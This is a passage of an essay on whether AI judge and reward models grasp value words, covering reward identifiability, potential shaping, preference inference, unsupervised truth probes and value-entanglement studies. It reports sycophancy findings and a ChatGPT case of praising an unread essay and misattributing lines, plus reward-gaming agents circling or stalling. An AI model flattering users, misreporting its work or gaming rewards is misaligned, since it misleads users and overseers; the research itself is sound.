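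Their theory could therefore explain how a judge's "harmless" has meaning while leaving open which property it stands for. A judge may have much of the ordinary concept because it connects the word with "safe for children" and "needs no warning". It would still be hard to say whether an answer that frightens someone for her own good is harmless, and people might disagree about it too. Piantadosi and Hill add that researchers cannot tell which meanings a model has from its architecture or its training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Pavlick also regards the question as empirical. Specialists have not settled it. In a 2022 survey cited in that paper, about half of natural language processing researchers accepted that learning from text could be enough for a model to understand language in more than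 a trivial way.

### From the word to the score

Even if the judge's "harmless" has its public meaning, the reward may depend on something else. Speakers who borrow a word's reference from others can be very wrong about what it refers to. Luke, for example, can refer to Peano while being wrong about nearly everything that matters about him. Similarly, a judge could refer to harmlessness and be very bad at recognising it.

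In a hypothetical test, a judge marks 100 answers about household chemicals. Half contain a safety warning, and the warnings are unrelated to whether the advice is harmless.

| | Answers | Actually harmless | Marked harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 50 | 40 | 48 |
| Without a warning | 50 | 40 | 10 |

At least 8 marks in the first row and 30 in the second must be wrong by the standard of harmlessness. On the theory of borrowed reference, the judge has therefore made at least 38 false statements about harmlessness. But warnings largely determine the marks, and a policy trained on them will learn to add warnings. If the word refers to harmlessness, the engineers can call the marks mistaken, but that reference gives them no reason to expect the marks to be right.

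The theory would be just as true of a good judge as of this one, so the engineers need a different kind of evidence. They could test the judge by keeping the answers fixed and changing the rubric. Replacing "harmless" with an equivalent phrase, such as "unlikely to hurt anyone", should hardly change the marks, while replacing it with "amusing" should change them a lot. If the marks stayed the same in both cases, the word would have little to do with how the judge responded to the answers. Passing the test would show that the word made a difference, though the judge might still be using warnings as a sign of harmlessness.

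Stone and Stojnić point out that a reward model could favour certain words whatever those words convey in context. If a user asks whether P or Q is right and says he thinks it is P, a system trained to prefer agreeable openings might answer "Yes, it's Q" when Q is right, agreeing with him and then contradicting him. They also summarise work by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that many chatbots reliably gave more positive feedback on things in which the user had a personal stake. A judge with this bias would give the same essay a higher mark for "well argued" if the prompt said that the user had written it. Sharma and colleagues also found that non-expert raters, and models built on their preferences, often preferred a convincing answer that supported a user's mistake to one that corrected it.

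Judges can also be inconsistent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get incompatible answers at different times. If a judge calls an answer harmless in 7 runs out of 10, engineers can average the marks and use 0.7 as the reward. As with the human rater's mistakes, averaging reduces random errors but not a consistent bias, such as one towards warnings.

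What a number means also depends on how engineers obtain it. They may ask the judge to write a mark, such as "harmlessness: 8 out of 10", or read off the probability that it would answer "yes" to the question "Is this harmless?" A written mark can at least be read as an English statement that is true or false. The probability is a measurement of the network, and it is about harmlessness only if the engineers' use of it, or its history, makes it so. The total reward is less closely tied to the word "harmless", because it combines the marks for several criteria. A reward of 0.5 for advice on a wasp sting could mean that the advice was harmless but met no other criterion, or that it was accurate and easy to follow but harmful.

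### Stated standards and actual choices

A model's answer about what it values may not describe how it judges. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent, in a conversation that Stone and Stojnić examine. When she asked how it would know which were the strongest, ChatGPT replied with what amounts to a rubric, saying it would read them as an editor would, with attention to voice, craft, structure and originality, among other things. She then sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called the piece "stunning" although it had not retrieved the text. Later it attributed lines to her that she had not written.

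Stone and Stojnić argue that this criticism makes sense only if the words had their ordinary meanings, since otherwise the promise and the praise could not have been false or unfounded. The case also shows unusually clearly that a system can use words of praise without evaluating the thing praised, because the essay's text never reached the system and its craft could not have affected the praise. Stone and Stojnić chose the conversation because it was spectacular, and it involved a chatbot from early 2025, so it is little evidence of how often such things happen.

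A more systematic test would compare a model's stated values, its accuracy in applying the relevant word, and its choices. Suppose a judge model always ranks harmlessness above friendliness when asked. It then judges 100 pairs of answers in which one is more harmless and the other is friendlier. It correctly identifies the more harmless answer in 95 pairs, but when asked which answer is better overall, it picks the friendlier one in 60. In at least 55 pairs, then, it can identify the more harmless answer and still prefers the other, so misunderstanding the word "harmless" cannot explain those choices. Either its stated ranking is false, or something prevents that ranking from guiding its choices.

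The theory of borrowed reference helps explain how a judge model's stated priorities could differ from its choices. The sentence "I care most about avoiding harm" gets its meaning from people who have long said such things about themselves. That history connects the words with human motives, but not with the choices of a network that learned to produce them. Training may also have rewarded the sentence directly because raters liked it. If the company uses the judge's overall choices as the reward, those choices will shape the policy, regardless of the judge's stated priorities.

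### Standards for a role

A rubric can ask raters to apply a standard rather than state a preference. Suppose a rubric asks which of two replies is more courteous to a grieving customer. A rater who enjoys sarcasm marks the plain reply as better, though she would rather read the sarcastic one. The candidate "judged better by the rater" therefore covers both what she prefers and what she thinks meets the standard. Training can easily lose this difference, because a reward model usually receives only the two replies and the mark, and the loss is the same whichever question she answered.

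*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. It criticises current techniques for treating judgements about whether an answer meets a particular norm as preferences about what is best overall. A judge with a written rubric can distinguish the two more easily than a reward model that never receives the instructions, because the judge's input includes the standard. Engineers can change the role that the rubric describes to test whether the judge applies that standard or gives high marks to whatever it would have favoured anyway.

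"Harmless" may not even have a definite meaning without the role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a five-year-old boy who, at 130 centimetres, is tall for his age but not for a human being. The speaker's intention determines which comparison is relevant. Similarly, a day without food may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who takes insulin. A rubric for an assistant that serves diabetic patients makes clear whose safety matters. If the rubric only uses the word "harmless", the judge has to rely on its training to interpret it, and two judges may interpret it differently.

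## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Two judge models can apply different definitions of "harmless" and still give matching marks on every answer in training. Different reward functions can likewise fit the same behaviour, and for some kinds of data mathematicians have worked out exactly which ones do.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function f. If R is a reward function, f(R) is everything that an observer with unlimited data would see, such as the behaviour of a system that maximizes R, or the choices of a rater who ranks outcomes by R. The observer cannot distinguish R from any other reward function in the set

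{R′ : f(R′) = f(R)}.

If more than one reward function fits the same behaviour, the reward function is only partially identifiable from that behaviour. The set of reward functions that fit is the formal counterpart of a group of properties that all fit one functional role.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which behaviour is best, so engineers who only want the best behaviour can use the original or the doubled rewards in any environment. The ambiguity is harmful when the same behaviour is best under each reward function only in situations covered by the training data. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the same behaviour was best whether the reward was for getting the coin or for reaching the end.

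### Different rewards, same choices

Potential shaping is a less obvious harmless change. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each situation and 0 to the end of an episode. Then replace the reward for going from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount from the value function's equation. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that a system goes from A to B, for a reward of 0, and from B to the end, for a reward of 10. Let Φ be 2 at A and 5 at B. The shaped rewards are

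0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 and 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5.

The return from A (the discounted sum of rewards) was 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It is now 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, so it has fallen by 2, which is Φ(A).

The same thing happens on every path. The discounted shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of each intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first part is 0 if the episode has ended, and it shrinks towards 0 if the episode goes on for ever. Every path from the same starting point therefore loses the same amount, whatever the system does on the way. Adding a second route through C, where Φ is 0, illustrates this:

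| Route | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, end | 0, then 10 | 9 | 2.5, then 5 | 7 |
| A, C, end | 4, then 3 | 6.7 | 2, then 3 | 4.7 |

Shaping has reversed the order of the immediate rewards, so going to B now earns more than going to C. B is still the better choice, by the same margin of 2.3.

Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) introduced potential-based shaping so that engineers could give a learner extra rewards along the way without changing what it should do. The paper also traced some well-known failures to extra rewards of other kinds. In one, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for moving closer to its goal and learned to ride in circles indefinitely. The paper proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, may lead to worse behaviour unless one assumes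 more about the environment.

Even a learner's history may not reveal whether someone shaped its rewards or it simply started with higher value estimates. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that has the original rewards but starts with higher estimates. If the estimates start at 0, the first shaped step from A to B produces an error of 2.5. If they start at 2 for A and 5 for B, the original reward of 0 produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2, which is also 2.5.

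A role theorist can accept all of this if the role is guiding choice. The original and shaped rewards differ for single steps, but they always rank the courses of action open to a system in the same way, so the theorist can say that both are about which course is better. The ambiguity would matter more for a word like "good", which people use to compare lives and circumstances as well as options. Being at B is better than being at A under the original rewards, with returns of 10 and 9, but worse under the shaped rewards, with returns of 5 and 7. The role of "good" in guiding choice would not settle which of these comparisons is right.

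### Agreement that ends with training

Suppose an assistant can either answer a question immediately or ask the user for details first. In training, an immediate answer solves the user's problem half the time. One reward function gives 10 for a solved problem and 0 for an unsolved one, and another does the reverse. Both give 6 for asking first, so both favour asking over an immediate answer, which averages 5. After deployment the questions are easier, and immediate answers solve 90 per cent of problems. An immediate answer then averages 9 under the first function and 1 under the second, so only the second still favours asking.

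| Expected reward | If solved problems earn 10 | If unsolved problems earn 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking first | 6 | 6 |
| Answering at once, in training | 5 | 5 |
| Answering at once, after deployment | 9 | 1 |

An observer who saw only the assistant's choices in training could not tell these two reward functions apart, although one rewards success and the other failure. Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If the data depend only on the expected total reward of each action, they leave an action's reward almost unconstrained wherever its consequences differ from those in training. After deployment, the true expected reward of answering at once could be any number. This strong result holds only if rewards depend on what an action leads to, and not just on the situation and the action.

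Asking people to compare outcomes directly gives more information, and their mistakes can add to it. Suppose three outcomes are worth either 0, 4 and 10 or 0, 6 and 10. A rater who never errs ranks them the same way in both cases, so her choices do not show whether the middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and the worst, which is worth 5. But if her errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, she errs more often when two outcomes are closer in value. With unlimited comparisons, the frequency of her errors would then show how far apart the outcomes are.

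But this depends on the pattern of the errors. A consistent bias, such as the rater's bias towards fluent answers, does not fit the model's assumptions about noise. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real human data rarely fit such assumptions perfectly.

### Preferences and irrationality

A harder problem arises when the observer does not know how rational the person is. Suppose Mara drives to work every day. She may prefer driving and choose sensibly, or she may prefer walking and be very bad at getting what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is Mara's reward function, and p is her planner, which includes all her biases and turns any reward function into a way of behaving. Her behaviour is π = p(R).

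The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof is one line: there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs that behaviour. Further observation cannot help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Mara would do in every situation. The assistant's case is different because observations in more environments would narrow the candidates.

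One might hope to exclude strange explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and consider three explanations that nobody would accept:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Always produces Mara's actual behaviour | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Mara does, 0 for anything else |
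| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Mara does, 0 for anything else |

The second pair resembles the deviant interpretation in the bubble argument, on which she values pressing a button for its own sake. All three pairs are nearly as simple as any explanation could be. Applying p to R yields Mara's behaviour, so a program that produces any correct pair needs only a short addition to produce her behaviour. A program that produces her behaviour, in turn, needs only a few more lines to produce each pair in the table.

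A sensible explanation, by contrast, has to specify Mara's biases. Experimenters have found that people will pay more for goods after thinking about an irrelevant high number, and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her would include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is probably much more complex than the three in the table, but their arguments for this are informal.

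They also prove that a sensible pair (p, R) and its reversal (−p, −R) are about equally simple. The reversed Mara wants the opposite of everything the sensible Mara wants, but her planning works against her own aims, so she behaves identically. This is the permutation problem with planning in place of the training rule.

### Can simplicity do better?

A serious objection to the conjecture is that Mara's behaviour is complex too, so showing that the sensible pair is complex is not enough. Her aims and biases might be the most compact explanation of what she does, which would make the sensible pair the simplest of all. This remains possible even though humans judge rationality differently across cultures and philosophers have never written down a full theory of it.

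If the argument discredits simplicity as a guide to Mara's aims, it also seems to discredit simplicity as a guide to the laws of nature, where most people trust it. Physicists explain events by laws together with an initial state. But one could easily use any correct physical theory to construct a law that lists exactly the events that happen. Combined with an empty initial state, that law would fit the same events.

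Both objections weaken the case for the conjecture, but neither makes simplicity a safe guide to preferences. If the sensible pair is the simplest and its reversal takes 5 extra bits to write, a standard simplicity prior, which halves the probability for each extra bit, makes the reversal 1/32 as probable. That is a narrow margin when one explanation implies helping Mara and the other implies thwarting her, and a different programming language could remove it. In physics, two sign changes that cancel out are harmless as long as people use the whole theory. But someone who wants to help Mara uses her reward function without her planner, so a sign change in the reward function would no longer be cancelled.

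Armstrong and Mindermann note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot justify them. One example would be that nobody prefers the opposite of everything she pursues.

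### Inferring values through beliefs

One way to add assumptions is to model what the human evaluator believes. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) suppose that the true value of a system's behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator cares about it. Her rating is the same weighted sum, but with the features she *believes* are present.

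This simplified version of one of their examples uses four computer programs and invented ratings. In the table, 1 means that the evaluator thinks the feature is present.

| Program | Security flaw | Syntax error | Simple | Valid | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Program R has a security flaw, but she has missed it. Suppose first that she has rated only P, Q and R. Her rating of R shows that validity is worth 4 to her, and it follows that simplicity is worth 1 and a syntax error −2. Her ratings leave the value of a security flaw open, because she does not believe that she has seen one. Both −5 and +5 would fit, and +5 would lead a system to add flaws deliberately.

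Her rating of S removes the ambiguity. She notices the flaw in S, so her rating of −1 equals 4 + x, which gives x = −5. The engineers can then work out that R is worth 4 − 5 = −1 to her, although she rated it 4. She has not corrected her mistake about R, but they can allow for it.

Lang and Forré characterize what remains ambiguous in general. Let E be the linear map from the evaluator's values for features to her ratings, and Λ the map from those values to the true value of each possible behaviour. If V is the space of feature values that the engineers consider possible, the remaining ambiguity is

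Λ(ker E ∩ V).

Here ker E contains every change to her feature values that would leave all her ratings the same, and Λ translates those changes into differences in true value. The ambiguity disappears if every such change in V also leaves the true values the same. This holds whenever the features of each possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the features she believes she has seen.

This could help with the 30 mistaken marks. The rater may like fluency more than accuracy, or she may care about accuracy but mistake the fluent answers for accurate ones. If she marks an answer down whenever she notices an error, that is evidence for the second explanation, and the engineers can lower her marks for answers whose errors she missed.

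This method requires the engineers to know which features the evaluator cares about, which features each behaviour really has, and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" always satisfies the mathematics. True value is then how good the behaviour is, and a rating is how good the evaluator thinks it is, but anyone who already knew how good each behaviour was would not need her ratings. Lang and Forré also prove that a less exact model can suffice if it can represent everything the correct one can and adds no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained networks, but have not tested this.

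### Treating means as ends

Even a rater with accurate beliefs can mislead a learner, because people choose things for their consequences. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. In both cases, being moved to choose vegetables is part of the functional role.

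The main example has three states. A system waits in a common state, where it gets no reward, until it has a chance to move on. It then passes through an intermediate state, where the reward is −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward M before returning to the common state. It can also choose to stay in the intermediate state.

Suppose that M is 1,000 and the wait lasts 100 steps on average. A complete round takes 102 steps and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step. Now suppose that engineers learn a slightly wrong reward function, made up of 95 per cent true reward and 5 per cent value, where value includes the rewards that a state leads to. Setting the value of the common state to 0 gives these figures:

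| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 979 | 48 |
| Goal | 1,000 | 990 | 999.5 |

The full round earns about 10.3 per step under the learned reward, whereas staying in the intermediate state earns 48. A system that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result in this environment. With these numbers, a mixture containing just over 1 per cent value would have been enough to cause this.

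The intermediate state is valuable only because the system can reach the goal from it, but the system receives the learned reward at every step it spends there. Potential shaping avoids this by adding a state's potential, after discounting, when the system arrives and subtracting the potential when it leaves, so the system cannot accumulate extra reward by circling or waiting.

Standard reward learning can confuse reward with value. It assumes that people compare two stretches of behaviour by the rewards within them. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also count the future rewards they expect from the state where each stretch ends. If every comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. With longer stretches, it is a mixture of reward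 and value.

Their theorem about severe failure covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar failures where the best states are hard to revisit and an unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to stay in. A failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge seems to fit this pattern. Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function that gave high rewards for climbing a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top of the ladder and never finished the level. However, nobody has shown that the learned reward was a mixture of exactly the kind the theorem assumes.

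### What a theory of roles may assume

These results suggest several ways to identify a unique reward function, apart from harmless differences. Observers could assume they know how rewards lead to a person's choices, including her biases. They could assume they know her beliefs and how far she chooses things as means to other ends. For rational agents, they could instead observe behaviour in a wide enough range of environments. Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if neither contains all the information in the other.

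A role-based theory can draw on behaviour across the range of environments, because a functional role includes what a state would cause in situations that never arise. The role therefore includes what the assistant would do if immediate answers solved 90 per cent of problems, even if training never included such questions and engineers don't know what it would do.

Assumptions about rationality are harder to justify. Jackson could take them from folk opinion, which includes many claims about when people choose badly, such as when they are tired or drunk. Those claims help to define the role of human desires, but nobody has shown that they hold for a trained network. Williams can reject the reversed Mara because she responds terribly to her reasons. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and he defends it. A theorist who wants to describe the role in purely causal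 terms cannot rely on a normative assumption.

A theory can legitimately make assumptions about beliefs if it has to explain only one word or signal and can take the rest of the mind as given. Those assumptions become circular if the theory also has to explain what the beliefs are about. The same problem arises when distinguishing means from ends. We can find out whether Alice eats vegetables for her health by asking what she would choose if she thought ice cream was equally healthy, but we need to know which of her states is the belief about health.

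A role theorist can also appeal to causes and effects inside a system, since these are part of a functional role. The theorem about Mara concerns only her outward behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difference with a second Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, and both lead her to call.

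Her reasoning could distinguish them. In one version, a program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, the program estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But we can infer what she wants from the programs only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" estimates that chance. A brain has no such labels, so an observer would have to find out what each internal state responds to and what it does.

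## Finding a value concept inside a network by its role

Engineers can read and change every internal state of a trained network, which nobody can do with a brain. These states, called activations, are lists of numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a text. The usual way to find a concept in them is to train a probe, a small classifier, on labelled examples, such as a thousand sentences marked as French or not French. This is harder for what the network itself believes or values, because nobody has the labels. Some researchers have therefore described a concept by its logical or causal pattern and searched the activations for whatever fits, starting with truth.

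### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that truth is consistent in ways that few other features are. A statement and its negation, for example, cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write two versions, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No".
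2. Run both versions through a language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activation for all texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a probe p, which turns activations into a number between 0 and 1, to minimize the following loss over all the questions:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}².

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

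| p(x+) | p(x−) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Swapping the two numbers in the first row leaves the loss at 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". This is the permutation problem again, and Burns and colleagues solve it by choosing the direction that agrees with more than half of the known answers.

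The loss also has a more serious problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that truth has no special claim to a low loss. Let h be any feature that is either 1 or 0 for each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h, then

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0, and

min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because one of the two numbers is 0.

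The loss is therefore zero whatever h is. A second theorem starts from a trained probe. Replacing each of the probe's two numbers, p, with 1 − p wherever its verdict differs from h gives a new probe whose verdicts match h. The new probe has the same loss as the old one, once a slight asymmetry in the original formula is corrected.

These proofs don't show that the method will fail. A simple probe may be unable to count letters, and training will tend to find whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations, which could still be truth.

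### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on several language models, including DeepMind's Chinchilla. In one experiment, the probe was supposed to discover whether film reviews were positive. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, the level of chance, and many probes perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

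The next experiment used opinions, which are more common in real datasets than stray words like "banana". Each prompt included a statement, again chosen at random, that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or that she thought it was negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion, though Farquhar and colleagues point out that they may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places. A subtler version left out her opinion of the text in question and only showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in the random numbers their training started from.

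The consistency requirement also seems to have contributed little to the method's successes. Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS with a standard statistical technique that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed more often than expected from their accuracies alone. Scott Emmons calculated from the original results that the simpler technique is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS.

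Other work from 2023, which Farquhar and colleagues review, improved the method but did not support its rationale. Fry and colleagues changed the loss and got better accuracy, but their probes' outputs clustered around 0.5, which makes them hard to interpret as probabilities. Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the method sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

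Researchers could demand more consistency, for instance by requiring the probe to respect every rule of logic. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough. A language model has to predict what other people will write, so it is useful for it to represent what they believe, and the beliefs of a political party or a famous scientist may be as consistent as any the model has of its own. Burns had suggested that there would be few features this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many. If they are right, adding rules of logic will not separate the model's own beliefs from other people's. It might be better to test the features causally, by altering each one and seeing which alterations change what the model does when it isn't imitating anyone.

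### Searching by shape

Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team that included June Ku, generalized the idea to other concepts. Researchers list some related concepts, write down the relations between them, and turn each relation into a penalty for features that violate it. They then search the network for the features with the smallest total penalty. Hänni compares this with the Ramsey–Lewis method of definition, but restricts the search to features the network has learned to compute, because convoluted, grue-like properties can satisfy almost any theory. When Hänni proposed the framework, the team had not yet run the suggested new experiments.

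One suggested target is utility, the number that a rational agent is supposed to assign to each outcome. Consider a gamble with a probability q of outcome A and otherwise outcome B. Its utility should be

u(gamble) = q × u(A) + (1 − q) × u(B).

Expected length satisfies this equation. If an assistant is equally likely to write 100 words or 300, the expected length is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200. Expected helpfulness and expected approval satisfy it too. Hänni acknowledges that the expected value of any quantity does, and suggests using prompts or further training to make a model's preferences more prominent. This would work only if those preferences became more prominent than every other quantity that satisfies the equation.

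Studies of choices have a similar limit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) makes a model choose between options by producing a single token, and uses the scores from which the model computes each token's probability. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores determines the odds of the choice. Six indices then measure how well the choices obey the axioms of utility theory and related conditions. Good results would be evidence that some quantity orders the options, but they would not identify that quantity, because a system that always preferred longer answers could also be perfectly consistent.

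A search for "good" would therefore need constraints specific to value. Four candidates come from the theories of normative words, and they exclude different rivals:

| Constraint on the feature | Rivals it excludes | Rivals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| It ranks options | Features without an order, such as an answer's topic or language | Anything that comes in degrees, including length and emotional intensity |
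| It has "bad" as its opposite | Intensity and importance, which are high for both a rescue and a murder | Length, the rater's approval, and the right scale upside down |
| Raising it for an option makes the system more likely to choose that option | The upside-down scale, and Alice's preferences if the system doesn't act on them | Whatever the system actually pursues, even if that is length |
| It responds to reasons for and against an option | Length and confidence, if padding is no reason to prefer an answer | Properties that the same reasons support, such as what an expert would have preferred |

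A feature that merely records the decision would also satisfy the third constraint. If a state means "I am about to answer A", raising it will produce the answer A without any evaluation. Researchers can rule out this explanation by checking that the feature also varies when the system reads about a single option and has nothing to choose.

The fourth constraint does the most to exclude length but is the hardest to state in causal terms. A signal that tracked length would rise on learning that an answer is longer than it looked, just as a signal that tracked helpfulness would fall on learning that the answer contains an error, so both respond to evidence. The constraint excludes length only if we already assume that extra words are no reason to prefer an answer. That is a normative assumption of the kind needed to infer Mara's preferences from her driving.

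Even together, the constraints leave open which kind of good the feature concerns, because correct grammar, high prices and kind acts all come in degrees, have opposites, and guide somebody's choices.

### Moral, grammatical and economic value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested whether language models keep these three kinds of good apart. The researchers started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes, for 68 in total. A second set of 68 used the same actions but added an irrelevant object at four price levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a nurse's watch, which is a cheap Casio in one version and an expensive Omega in another.

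For comparison, one group of 67 English speakers rated the morality of the sentences in the first set, and another group of 67 rated their grammar. Each sentence received an average of 41 ratings for morality and 41 for grammar. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

More than thirty models answered the same questions and also rated the value of the objects. Their moral ratings followed the human ones closely, with correlations of at least 0.91, and hardly depended on grammar or price. Many of their other ratings did depend on morality, as these examples show:

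| Model | Grammar ratings and morality | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and actual prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a correct sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77. It rated the grammar of a sentence about paying for clean water at 9.29, although that sentence, as the paper quotes it, contains a small mistake ("my retirement saving"). The strongest commercial models showed little or none of this confusion of morality with grammar. The number of parameters in a model was almost unrelated to the amount of confusion.

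Cho and colleagues tested whether moral and grammar ratings are correlated only because crimes and grammatical mistakes are both unusual in text and models give unusual text low ratings. The correlation was still 0.40 for sentences that were about equally predictable at every level of grammar.

The evidence about prices is weaker. No people rated the objects, so the study compares models with shop prices rather than human judgement. The prompt also asked models to rate "the sentence" by the value of the object in it, with −10 for things worth almost nothing, and that wording may have caused some of the confusion.

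Cho and colleagues also looked inside the models, where they found a moral direction by subtracting the average activation for 48 sentences about bad acts from the average for 48 about good acts. They found grammatical and economic directions in the same way. A sentence's position along a direction is the inner product of its activation with that direction. Positions along the moral direction matched human ratings of 464 other scenarios, while none of the directions predicted unrelated qualities such as the size of animals.

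In Qwen 2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical positions of the 68 sentences had a correlation of up to 0.75. As with the ratings, morality affected a sentence's grammatical position along with grammar, but grammar had little effect on its moral position. Moral and economic positions had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one, so in the middle layer the kinder acts tended to be on the cheaper side.

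For commercial models whose activations are secret, the researchers used embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. They defined each direction by contrasting phrases, such as "well written" and "poorly written". In OpenAI's embedding model, texts' positions along the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.80. The grammatical positions had a correlation of only 0.14 with human grammar ratings, but 0.68 with human moral ratings. The phrases may have picked out something like general approval instead of the model's concept of grammar.

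### One concept or several that interfere

If a direction plays a causal role, changing it should change the ratings. Cho and colleagues replaced each activation x with

x′ = x − 2(d · x)d,

where d is the moral direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting (d · x)d once would remove the moral component. Subtracting it twice reverses it, so that a component of 3 becomes −3. The researchers reversed the component because simply removing it had not given reliable results in their checks.

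Reversing the moral component in the middle layers of Qwen 2.5 7B reduced the correlation between its moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. The same intervention moved its grammar ratings closer to human ones and raised the correlation between its price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings on animal size and other control tasks did not change consistently. Two other models gave similar results, though the effect varied from layer to layer.

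This suggests several concepts that interfere with each other rather than one shared concept. If a single quantity determined all the ratings, every grammatical mistake would also lower the moral rating, and damaging that quantity would disrupt all the ratings. A better description of the grammar rating is g + c × m, where g depends on grammar, m depends on morality, and c is how strongly m affects the rating. Reducing m then brings the rating closer to g.

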